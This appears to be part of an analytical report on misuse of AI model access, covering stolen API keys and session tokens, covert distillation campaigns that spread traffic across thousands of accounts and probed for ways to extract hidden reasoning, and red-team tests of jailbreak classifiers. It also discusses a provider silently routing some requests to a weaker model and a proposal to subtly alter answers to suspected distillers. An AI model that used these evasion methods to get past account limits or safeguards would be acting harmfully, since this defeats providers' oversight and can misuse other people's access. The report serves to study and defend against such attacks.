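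Multi-factor sign-in asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code or a physical security key. It doesn't protect an ordinary API key, because software sends the key without anyone logging in. It also doesn't stop theft after a login. Once a user signs in, the service gives their browser a session token as proof, and anyone who copies the token can skip the sign-in. Blackpanda's *LLMjacking* (2026) describes an attacker who reused a live session to take over a Singapore logistics group's cloud account. Blackpanda, which handled the incident, thinks malware on an unmanaged device stole the session. The credential had been on a criminal marketplace for a month. In one of Google's cases, attackers used a fake sign-up page to trick people into pasting data that contained an active token.

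Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use them. At a loss of $100,000 a day, a key that expires after an hour would limit the loss to about $4,200, provided that the thief can't get another one. Thieves often can, because malware that stays on a computer can collect each new credential, and an intruder with enough rights in a cloud account can create more. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on an attacker who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts to get around limits on the rate of requests. A program can also send many requests within an hour. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

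Usage alerts work best against thieves who use a model heavily. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told IT Brew that a company may notice someone using 2 billion tokens a day, which would cost $16,000 at the average price above, but may miss a more moderate user. One group tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off an alert, according to Help Net Security.

A spending cap limits the bill even if nobody is monitoring usage, but it doesn't prevent misuse that stays below the cap. If a thief reaches the cap, the company's own products may also lose access to the model, which gives the company a reason to set it high. An intruder with administrator rights may also be able to change the limits. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes an intruder who requested a larger GPU quota in the victim's account and then ran several large machines at the victim's expense.

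Sugue reports that Google therefore also recommends restricting each key to particular models and uses, and treating any unauthorised activation of a language model as a critical incident. The second measure seems especially useful for companies that don't use these models and so have no normal level of use to compare with. Microsoft advises customers to use identity-based sign-in with limited roles for live products, or else to monitor their keys and replace them regularly. But keys are the default for most Azure services, so customers have to do extra work to use the safer option.

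### How common the practice is

None of these reports gives a reliable estimate of how often thieves use stolen model access. Mandiant sees only companies that ask for help, and a company is more likely to ask after a bill of $100,000 than after an extra $50. Its cases therefore probably overstate the typical loss and miss many small thefts. Europe might be missing from Mandiant's list of regions because of which companies hired it. Anthropic says that it published its most notable cases and that they don't represent typical misuse.

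This trade shows some signs of growth. Infor.pl reports that Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence group told journalists his team had seen only a few such incidents at the start of 2026 and was now seeing an ecosystem. ITmedia reports that Google also found average prices for AI accounts on underground forums had more than doubled that year. Higher prices suggest stronger demand, though they could partly reflect more capable models or better-protected accounts. His team may be seeing more incidents partly because more victims now know what to look for.

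The larger numbers available are counts of attempted attacks rather than successful thefts. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026 on decoy servers, which researchers put online to attract attackers. One attacker's program can account for a great many of those sessions. To show how common successful theft is, a provider would need to publish how many of its active keys were found to be stolen over some period. Even that figure would leave out stolen keys whose owners never noticed the theft.

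## Distillation campaigns that evaded regional and account limits

Some buyers of resold access want very large numbers of answers to train a competing model. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese AI companies of collecting answers this way. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. If the accusations are right, the companies evaded this regional limit, as well as limits on how much one customer can use, by spreading their traffic over thousands of accounts.

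### How distillation works

Engineers call the model that supplies the examples the *teacher* and the model that learns from them the *student*. The student's developer collects prompts that cover the skills it should gain, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. After discarding bad answers, such as code that fails its tests, the developer trains the student to make the remaining ones more probable. Training does this by lowering

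$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,t-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of the teacher's answer to it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a student with weights $\theta$ assigns to that token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The sum is large when the student gives the teacher's answers a low probability, and it shrinks as the student learns to write similar answers. The formula uses the teacher's text but not its weights, so anyone who can buy the teacher's answers can train a student this way.

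A teacher can also grade a student's attempts at a task, and the developer can then train the student towards the attempts that scored well. The most valuable material is often the *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that this reasoning can contain information the answer leaves out. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore try to keep its full text from customers.

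Most distillation is legitimate. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Anthropic objects to covert, industrial-scale campaigns that copy a model's abilities without the developer's permission.

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the model itself, whereas distillation produces a different model that imitates the teacher, usually imperfectly and mainly on the skills that the prompts covered. The distiller also has to collect new answers whenever the teacher improves. Limits on usage volume hinder distillation more than training data extraction, because a distiller needs a great many new answers, while a single reproduced phone number can make extraction worthwhile.

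A student model may not inherit its teacher's safeguards. The filters around the teacher are separate programs on the provider's servers, so the student never receives them. The student can learn the teacher's trained refusals only if its training examples include refusals. A company that wants to improve its model's coding has little reason to ask dangerous questions, and it can delete any refusals it gets. The company can add its own safeguards, but that takes separate work.

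Dangerous skills may transfer more easily. OpenAI warns that a student model trained on harmless coding answers may learn skills that also help in an attack. Anthropic claims that in its own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either subject. Both companies benefit from this argument, but it is plausible because finding a bug to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it.

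### The accusations in 2026

On 12 February OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. It added that Chinese companies were relying on networks of unauthorised resellers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. On the same day Google described a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to copy its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English.

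Anthropic's first accusation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), attributes over 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

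DeepSeek accounted for under 1% of the total, but its requests were well chosen. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade answers against a rubric, and produce versions of politically sensitive answers that would pass Chinese censorship.

The US government also accused China of stealing AI secrets on 23 April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, made the accusation in a memo to the heads of federal agencies.

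In September, Anthropic attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Anthropic claims that Alibaba collected the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and used it to train versions 3.5 to 3.7 of its model, Qwen. Anthropic also attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot from May to July, 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, 3.4 million to Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) in 17 days of June and July, and 400,000 to Xiaomi in 20 days of March and April. It also describes the methods of MiniMax and SenseTime.

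Alibaba's total is more than nine times the combined February total for all three companies. The difference may reflect better detection as well as more distillation. The February post also doesn't give the length of the three companies' campaigns.

The same month, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. The agencies go further than Anthropic by calling distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

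### What the accounts reveal about detection

Dividing the number of exchanges by the number of accounts gives a rough idea of how unusual each account would have looked. Daily figures are possible only where Anthropic states the period the exchanges cover.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, February post | 16 million | 24,000 | about 670 | unknown |
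| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | at least about 5,000 | at most about 30,000 | at most about 330 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | about 860 | about 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days of collecting reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | about 2,800 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | about 270 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days of relayed requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 | about 6 |

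Anthropic says Alibaba used one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and then a second pool of unstated size, so its average over the three months may be well below 30,000. The agencies' advisory mentions "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which isn't enough for the same calculation.

Even on Alibaba's busiest day, each account sent about one request every 100 seconds on average. A single programmer can produce that much traffic with a coding agent, a program that works through a task in many steps and sends a request for each. The GPT-4 query limit mentioned earlier is equivalent to 720,000 queries a day, which would not have stopped any of these campaigns. The Moonshot accounts averaged about six requests a day, fewer than many ordinary users send. A few accounts may have been much busier than the average, but a provider that looked at one account at a time could easily have missed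 most of this traffic.

Lowering the request limit on each account would only partly hinder distillation. At 150 requests a day per account, a distiller would need 20,000 accounts to send 3 million requests a day, and Anthropic's February post described one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The lower limit would also stop many paying programmers halfway through a task.

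Distillation campaigns are easier to detect by comparing prompts across accounts than by looking at a single prompt. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asking for careful data analysis with complete reasoning is harmless on its own, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest a campaign. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times.

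### What resellers add

Proxy resellers, which Chinese customers call "transfer stations", make these links harder to find. They open large numbers of accounts with false identities or use other people's stolen keys, and they spread requests across the provider's own API and the cloud companies that also sell access to the model. When the provider bans one account, they switch to another. Resellers also mix a distiller's requests with those of unrelated customers, so the provider sees ordinary conversations and distillation coming from the same account.

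Some resellers also save their customers' conversations with American models and sell them, often without the customers' knowledge. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The shell company offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax used it to collect training data. A company that buys transcripts doesn't need access to the provider's models, so limits on its own access don't prevent it from getting the data.

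Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek similarly used their own customers, secretly forwarding some of their requests to Claude and keeping answers for training. Moonshot's customers saw Claude's answers and thought they came from Moonshot's model, Kimi. Some of the forwarded requests contained passwords, internal documents and personal data. The Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking resellers described earlier did the reverse, selling access to Claude but supplying another model.

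### How strong the evidence is

The detailed counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic also has a political interest, because it supports US limits on chip exports. In its February post, it argues that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is, and that this strengthens the case for those limits.

Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata, and shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic also matched some accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence reasonably supports the claim that a company's employees used Claude, but outsiders can't check the data. The counts per company are less certain than the attributions because customers share resellers. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's second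 pool also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so it had to decide which requests belonged to which company.

The accused companies have said little that helps test these claims. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment in September. Z.ai did not immediately respond in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Companies often don't comment on the day they are accused, and their silence isn't evidence of guilt.

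Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own and received no response before publication. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of more than seven million pirated books in training, and OpenAI faces several copyright cases. These disputes weaken the companies' moral complaint, but they aren't evidence about whether the campaigns took place.

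It is harder to establish how much the copied answers contributed to the Chinese models. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urged policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they lock in new restrictions on AI models. Anthropic published its largest figures after Sokhansanj wrote this in July, but they count what the companies collected and don't measure its effect.

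A student model can improve by training on copied reasoning or by reinforcement learning, in which it practises on tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good scores. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* describes conflicting results on which method, used alone, improves reasoning more. Developers increasingly combine the two, so it is difficult to tell from a finished model how much of its ability came from the copied reasoning.

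Anthropic's best argument is that distillation substantially improved models in its own research, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The campaigns therefore probably made a real difference to the Chinese models. Measuring how much would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, which only its developer could do.

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that a US government centre rated Zhipu's GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Anthropic says Zhipu distilled cyber skills from leading American models while developing GLM-5.3. The rating makes the loss of safeguards more worrying, but it doesn't show how much of the model's skill came from distillation.

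### The advisory's dates

The joint advisory could have provided a second source, although Anthropic had been sharing technical details with the authorities, so the agencies' findings may not be independent of its own. The advisory also contains an error in its account of DeepSeek. It claims that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train its models V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the twelve did not exist by then:

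| Model on the advisory's list | Release | Before R1? | Within the stated period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The agencies may have meant later versions as well. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, but that was before GPT-5 came out. It released successors to V3 later in 2025 and could have used GPT-5's answers for those, but in that case the advisory gives the wrong period. Or someone may have merged lists from different years.

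The error most affects the advisory's claim about cost. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gave a training cost of $5.6 million, which the agencies call misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Only answers collected before V3 was finished could support that criticism. Of the twelve models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available in time. DeepSeek may well have distilled them, but listing all twelve makes the evidence look broader than it is.

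A smaller oddity is that Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use, so getting answers from that model would not have required evading any access limit. These oddities are a reason for caution about using the advisory to settle which American model contributed to which Chinese one. They don't show that the agencies are wrong about distillation in general, and the agencies may have evidence they can't publish.

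### Defences against distillation

Providers can ask customers to prove who they are. After the first campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on education, security research and startup accounts, the types fraudsters had exploited most often. By September it could also require an identity check when an account seemed to be reselling access or operating from an unsupported country, and it banned accounts that failed. These checks make fake accounts more expensive, but someone with a key stolen from a legitimate company can use an account that may already have passed them.

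Traffic analysis means looking for patterns in how customers use the model. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and for subscriptions with far more use than their price suggests. Chinese companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared each one among a team of developers. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it can ban them together. But after Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

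A single provider may also see only part of a campaign. When Zhipu was preparing GLM-5.3, it had another American company's model solve security exercises and used Claude mainly to grade the results. The two companies would have to share information to connect the grading that Anthropic saw with the solutions that the other company saw. The agencies recommend such sharing. The White House also planned to tell American companies about foreign distillation attempts, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

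Better safeguards at one provider can move a campaign elsewhere. Zhipu first tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable 5, but the model's stricter safeguards hindered the attempt. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and the other company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

Other measures make the copied text less useful. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning, and Anthropic has made it harder for them to recover the full version by editing earlier parts of a conversation. One company had sent over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique, to find out which would reveal the reasoning. Most techniques failed, and the company used the few successful ones in a larger campaign.

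OpenAI tested similar protections internally by having an automated attacker try to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer. On average, 54.0% of attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra's first set of protections, compared with 0.2% against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. An average over attempts can understate the risk, since a distiller who finds one reliable technique can use it repeatedly.

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) rewrote the teacher's reasoning instead of hiding it, so that a student would learn less from it while the final answer stayed correct. Simply instructing a language model to do the rewriting worked well and did not worsen the teacher's performance. Their method can also leave a statistical mark that shows up in a student trained on the text, which would give a provider better evidence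 than traffic logs alone. A distiller might still clean the text before using it, as Zhipu allegedly did with the reasoning it collected.

### Anthropic's claim of a 90 to 99 percent reduction

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%, according to early evidence. The Straits Times reported the underlying measurement as a 10- to 100-fold drop in the tokens of Claude's reasoning that distillers extracted, which is the same reduction.

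Anthropic's new methods restrict how reasoning data can move between accounts and add a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it. The company also bans persistent abusers, caps their usage or charges them for blocked requests. It says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue.

The measurement covers reasoning, so it doesn't show how many final answers distillers still collect, which are less valuable to them but still useful. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it knows about. If it used to see all 100 units extracted each month and now sees 5, the reduction looks like 95%. But if distillers have moved another 20 units to a route that Anthropic doesn't monitor, the true reduction is 75%. The range also covers a large difference in volume. If the reduction applied equally to exchanges, a 99% cut in Alibaba's 151 million would leave 1.5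 million, but a 90% cut would leave 15 million, nearly as many as Anthropic reported for all three companies in February.

### Altered responses and wrongly suspected customers

The joint advisory also recommends that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation requests, so that distillers gain less from them. Distillers whose requests are blocked know the provider has noticed them and can try something else, but they may train on a slightly worse answer without realising.

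But the provider will sometimes suspect the wrong customer. Anthropic reports a false positive rate below 0.1% for its new system. Even a rate this low can produce many mistakes when most requests are innocent. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that come from distillers, $d$ the share of those that the system flags, and $f$ the share of innocent requests that it flags by mistake. The innocent share of all flagged requests is then

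$$\frac{f(1-\pi)}{f(1-\pi)+d\pi}$$

Suppose $f$ is 0.1% and $d$ is 90%. If one request in a hundred comes from a distiller, about 10% of the flagged requests are false positives, and the share rises to about 53% if only one in a thousand does. A programmer whose coding agent sends a thousand requests a day could expect about one false flag daily. In practice, false flags would probably fall more heavily on some customers, such as researchers who send thousands of similar prompts to test a model.

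A customer whose request is blocked by mistake is inconvenienced but knows about it, and can complain or use another model. If the provider alters the answer instead, the customer pays for the text, trusts it and may build it into a product. According to the advisory, Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures. An alteration would have to be subtle enough to pass those checks, and an ordinary customer, who probably checks less carefully, would be even less likely to notice it.

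Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days. If Anthropic had altered those answers, the readers would have included engineers who thought they were using Kimi and had no part in the distillation. Resellers make this problem worse because they mix unrelated customers' requests with a distiller's, so those customers could receive altered answers too.

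In a related case, Anthropic disclosed in the technical documentation for Fable 5, released in June, that it would silently send some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that AI researchers objected and that Anthropic changed the policy within days. It apologised and promised to show customers every such switch and to give API users a reason. The policy concerned what customers were building, and the weaker model was presumably still meant to answer correctly, so deliberately giving worse answers would be harder to defend.

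A provider that secretly alters answers also comes close to doing what an attacker does when manipulating output. The intention is different, but a wrongly suspected customer can't tell that from the text. Summarising the reasoning for everyone avoids most of this problem, because the final answer stays as good as the model can make it and customers can know that they are reading a summary. A provider that still wants to alter answers could do so only for accounts that several independent signals link to a distiller, after checking that those accounts aren't carrying other people's requests.

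## Tests of safeguards that block dangerous requests

An access limit can also apply to customers whose identity, location and payments are in order. Safeguards let these customers use the model but withhold some of its abilities, such as help with making a chemical weapon. Those abilities remain in the weights. Anthropic's researchers work with *helpful-only* models, which are trained to be useful but not to refuse, and which answer questions that the public versions refuse. Someone who gets past a safeguard therefore gains abilities the developer had withheld, without needing a stolen key or a contractor's permissions.

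Safeguards can also depend on who the user is. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and OpenAI planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber and biological abilities of its GPT-5.6 models for trusted defenders. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

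### Refusals, classifiers and the threshold

A *jailbreak* is an input that bypasses a model's safeguards. Developers usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add separate classifiers that check the request, the answer or both. A classifier can block an answer when the model fails to refuse, and developers can update the classifier without retraining the model.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, compared the layers at Anthropic. They took a tenth of the queries that outside testers had sent to a guarded model and ran them against four setups:

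| Setup | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model trained to refuse | about 14% |
| The same, with a classifier on requests | 2% |
| The same, with classifiers on requests and answers | 0.5% |

The trained refusals contributed little here. The sample is unusual, though, because the testers had been trying to get past classifiers and had often changed the questions so much that even a model with no safeguards rarely gave a harmful answer.

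A classifier scores each text for how likely it is to be dangerous, and the developer chooses the score above which the system blocks it. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more legitimate requests from students, doctors and chemists. A block rate therefore means little without the rate of mistaken refusals, since a system that refused every request would block every attack.

### How Anthropic trains the classifiers

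Anthropic's method starts from a *constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary language that describe permitted and restricted content. Its rules on chemical weapons permit explanations of high-school chemistry but restrict advice on purifying controlled chemicals. A helpful-only model writes requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, recast some as known jailbreaks, and have a model invent further attacks. They also add harmless requests collected from contractors so that the classifiers learn to recognize ordinary use. The researchers can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples.

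The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads the answer while the model is writing it, so it can stop a harmful answer partway, and users don't have to wait while it checks a finished one. Its training mainly lowers

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big[\, y \log p_k + (1-y)\log(1-p_k) \,\big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the complete answer of $n$ tokens is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and $p_k$ is the classifier's estimate, after the first $k$ tokens, of the probability that the complete answer is harmful. A wrong estimate adds to the sum at every token, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer early. As training goes on, the researchers gradually replace $p_k$ with the highest estimate so far, to match how the system works in use, where a single score above the threshold ends the answer.

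### The red-team programme and the public challenge

*Red-teaming* means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues ran a red-teaming programme through HackerOne, a company that manages rewards for people who report flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part over two months. The participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for finding a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

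None of the 113 reports reached half of an unguarded model's level of detail on all ten questions, and nine reached it on more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. One report looked like a complete success at first, but it had benefited from a programming error in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

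The programme tested a prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, so no company could offer it to customers. The researchers then built a version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of harmless topics and new thresholds, and tested it with synthetic attacks about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of these attacks succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Running the classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%.

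The new version refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than the unguarded model. That is about 19 extra refusals in the random sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant, but the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The figure is also for a version that covers only chemical weapons. Similar classifiers with the broader rules from the red-team programme had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

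From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic also invited the public to try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four methods universal and another borderline, and paid out $55,000.

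The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger them and fix any weakness those users had found. But a determined group could spend much longer than the average participant's 11 hours, and wouldn't report its success.

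### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, attributed the first system's weaknesses partly to its use of two classifiers, one that checked only the request and one that checked only the answer. Some answers are recognisably harmful only when read with the request that produced them, so the researchers replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the answer together with the request.

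This cost about 50% more to run, so they added a cheaper classifier in front of it. The cheap one checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the expensive one, which decides whether to block them. If the first costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $r$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$c_1 + r\,c_2$$

In their system, $c_1$ was about a third of $c_2$ and $r$ was about 10%, so the two stages together used 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because the second stage clears most of them.

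Participants in another red-team programme attacked three systems. Cunningham and colleagues counted a *high-risk vulnerability* whenever a single method drew out answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Queries from testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
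| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The halved rate is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally easy to break and the 15 vulnerabilities fell at random among the queries, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break. Testers found four against the previous generation, after an average of 27 hours each by their own account, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

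The final version adds *probes*, very small classifiers that read the numbers the model already computes internally while it writes, so a probe adds almost no computation. One probe screens all traffic, and a second probe combined with a separate classifier decides the suspicious cases. The whole system needs a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. If the 23.7% measured in 2025 also holds for the previous generation in these tests, the added computation is now about 1%. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google, also describes saving computation by running light checks first and heavier ones for ambiguous cases.

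In over 1,700 hours of testing the final version, nobody found a method that got answers to all eight questions with the detail of an unguarded model. According to a footnote, experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage version, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. The result for the final version may therefore also depend on who tested it.

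### What counts as a successful attack

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why such results are hard to interpret. Much of the earlier research on attacks studied image classifiers. The attacker could change an image only very slightly and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label, so a computer could check both the size of the change and the label. With a language model, the attacker can write anything, and people have to judge what counts as a harmful answer.

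Anthropic's tests use other models to make that judgement. One model lists the key points in answers from an unguarded model, and another counts how many of them appear in the attacker's result. To pass in the red-team programme, an answer needed half the unguarded score, while the automated tests required a quarter of the topics and set other conditions. An answer can also earn points just by being long. Sharma and colleagues concluded that their most successful participants had mostly exploited the grading, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's. In the public challenge, a Claude model graded the submissions and refused to grade about 1% of them. Anthropic estimates that correcting such errors would have changed 0.26% of the outcomes.

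A jailbreak can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions, where it normally scored 74.2%. Its score fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. An attacker who uses a jailbreak may therefore get a wrong answer, and a beginner can't tell that it's wrong. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce accuracy less.

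Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected to the goal of the first programme. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues justify their focus on universal jailbreaks by the number of steps that making a weapon involves. Their best participant got detailed answers to six questions in ten. If each of $N$ steps needs its own detailed answer and the chances are independent, an attacker gets all of them with probability

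$$0.6^N$$

For ten steps this is about 0.6%. The researchers call their own, slightly more elaborate model illustrative. This kind of estimate is reasonable for a beginner who depends on the language model throughout. Someone with training may need help with only two or three steps, and can look elsewhere for anything the language model doesn't provide. The estimate also suits cyberattacks less well, since one working way into a system may be enough.

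### How much effort a jailbreak takes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the safeguards of several developers. AISI stated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. However, the expert time needed to get help with biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours between two leading models released six months apart. A publicly known weakness was enough to jailbreak the first model, while the second required a new method.

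That is a real improvement, but a comparison of two systems doesn't establish a steady trend. The hours are also hard to compare with Anthropic's, because AISI counts a specialist's time until success, whereas Anthropic's 1,700 hours include the time of people who failed. Work that takes an expert 7 hours may take a beginner weeks, as AISI expects, but a beginner who gets the finished method from someone else needs only minutes. The effort required could also fall again. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

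The progress has been uneven. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks broke some recent models, while others took specialists many hours to break. It was often much easier to get help with other kinds of harm than with biological misuse. Developers have concentrated their defences on biology, and AISI notes that requests with few innocent uses are easier to block. Harmful cyber requests are harder to separate from legitimate ones, because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. Attackers also get past safeguards outside tests. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that GTG-1002, an espionage group it linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude in attacks on companies and government agencies.

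AISI found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attacks. In data from a public competition, ability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, attributes gains in resistance to companies' targeted investment in classifiers and training. There is therefore little reason to expect a more capable model with the same defences to be harder to break.

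*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) compares developers by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get a model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the estimated costs for the four models differed more than a hundredfold. A criminal group could afford even $14,000, and an attacker can choose the model that is cheapest to jailbreak, as long as it is good enough for the task.

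OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that it has since strengthened the model's refusals. At the newer rate, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would still succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Classifiers and the detection of repeat offenders therefore still matter, and OpenAI uses both.

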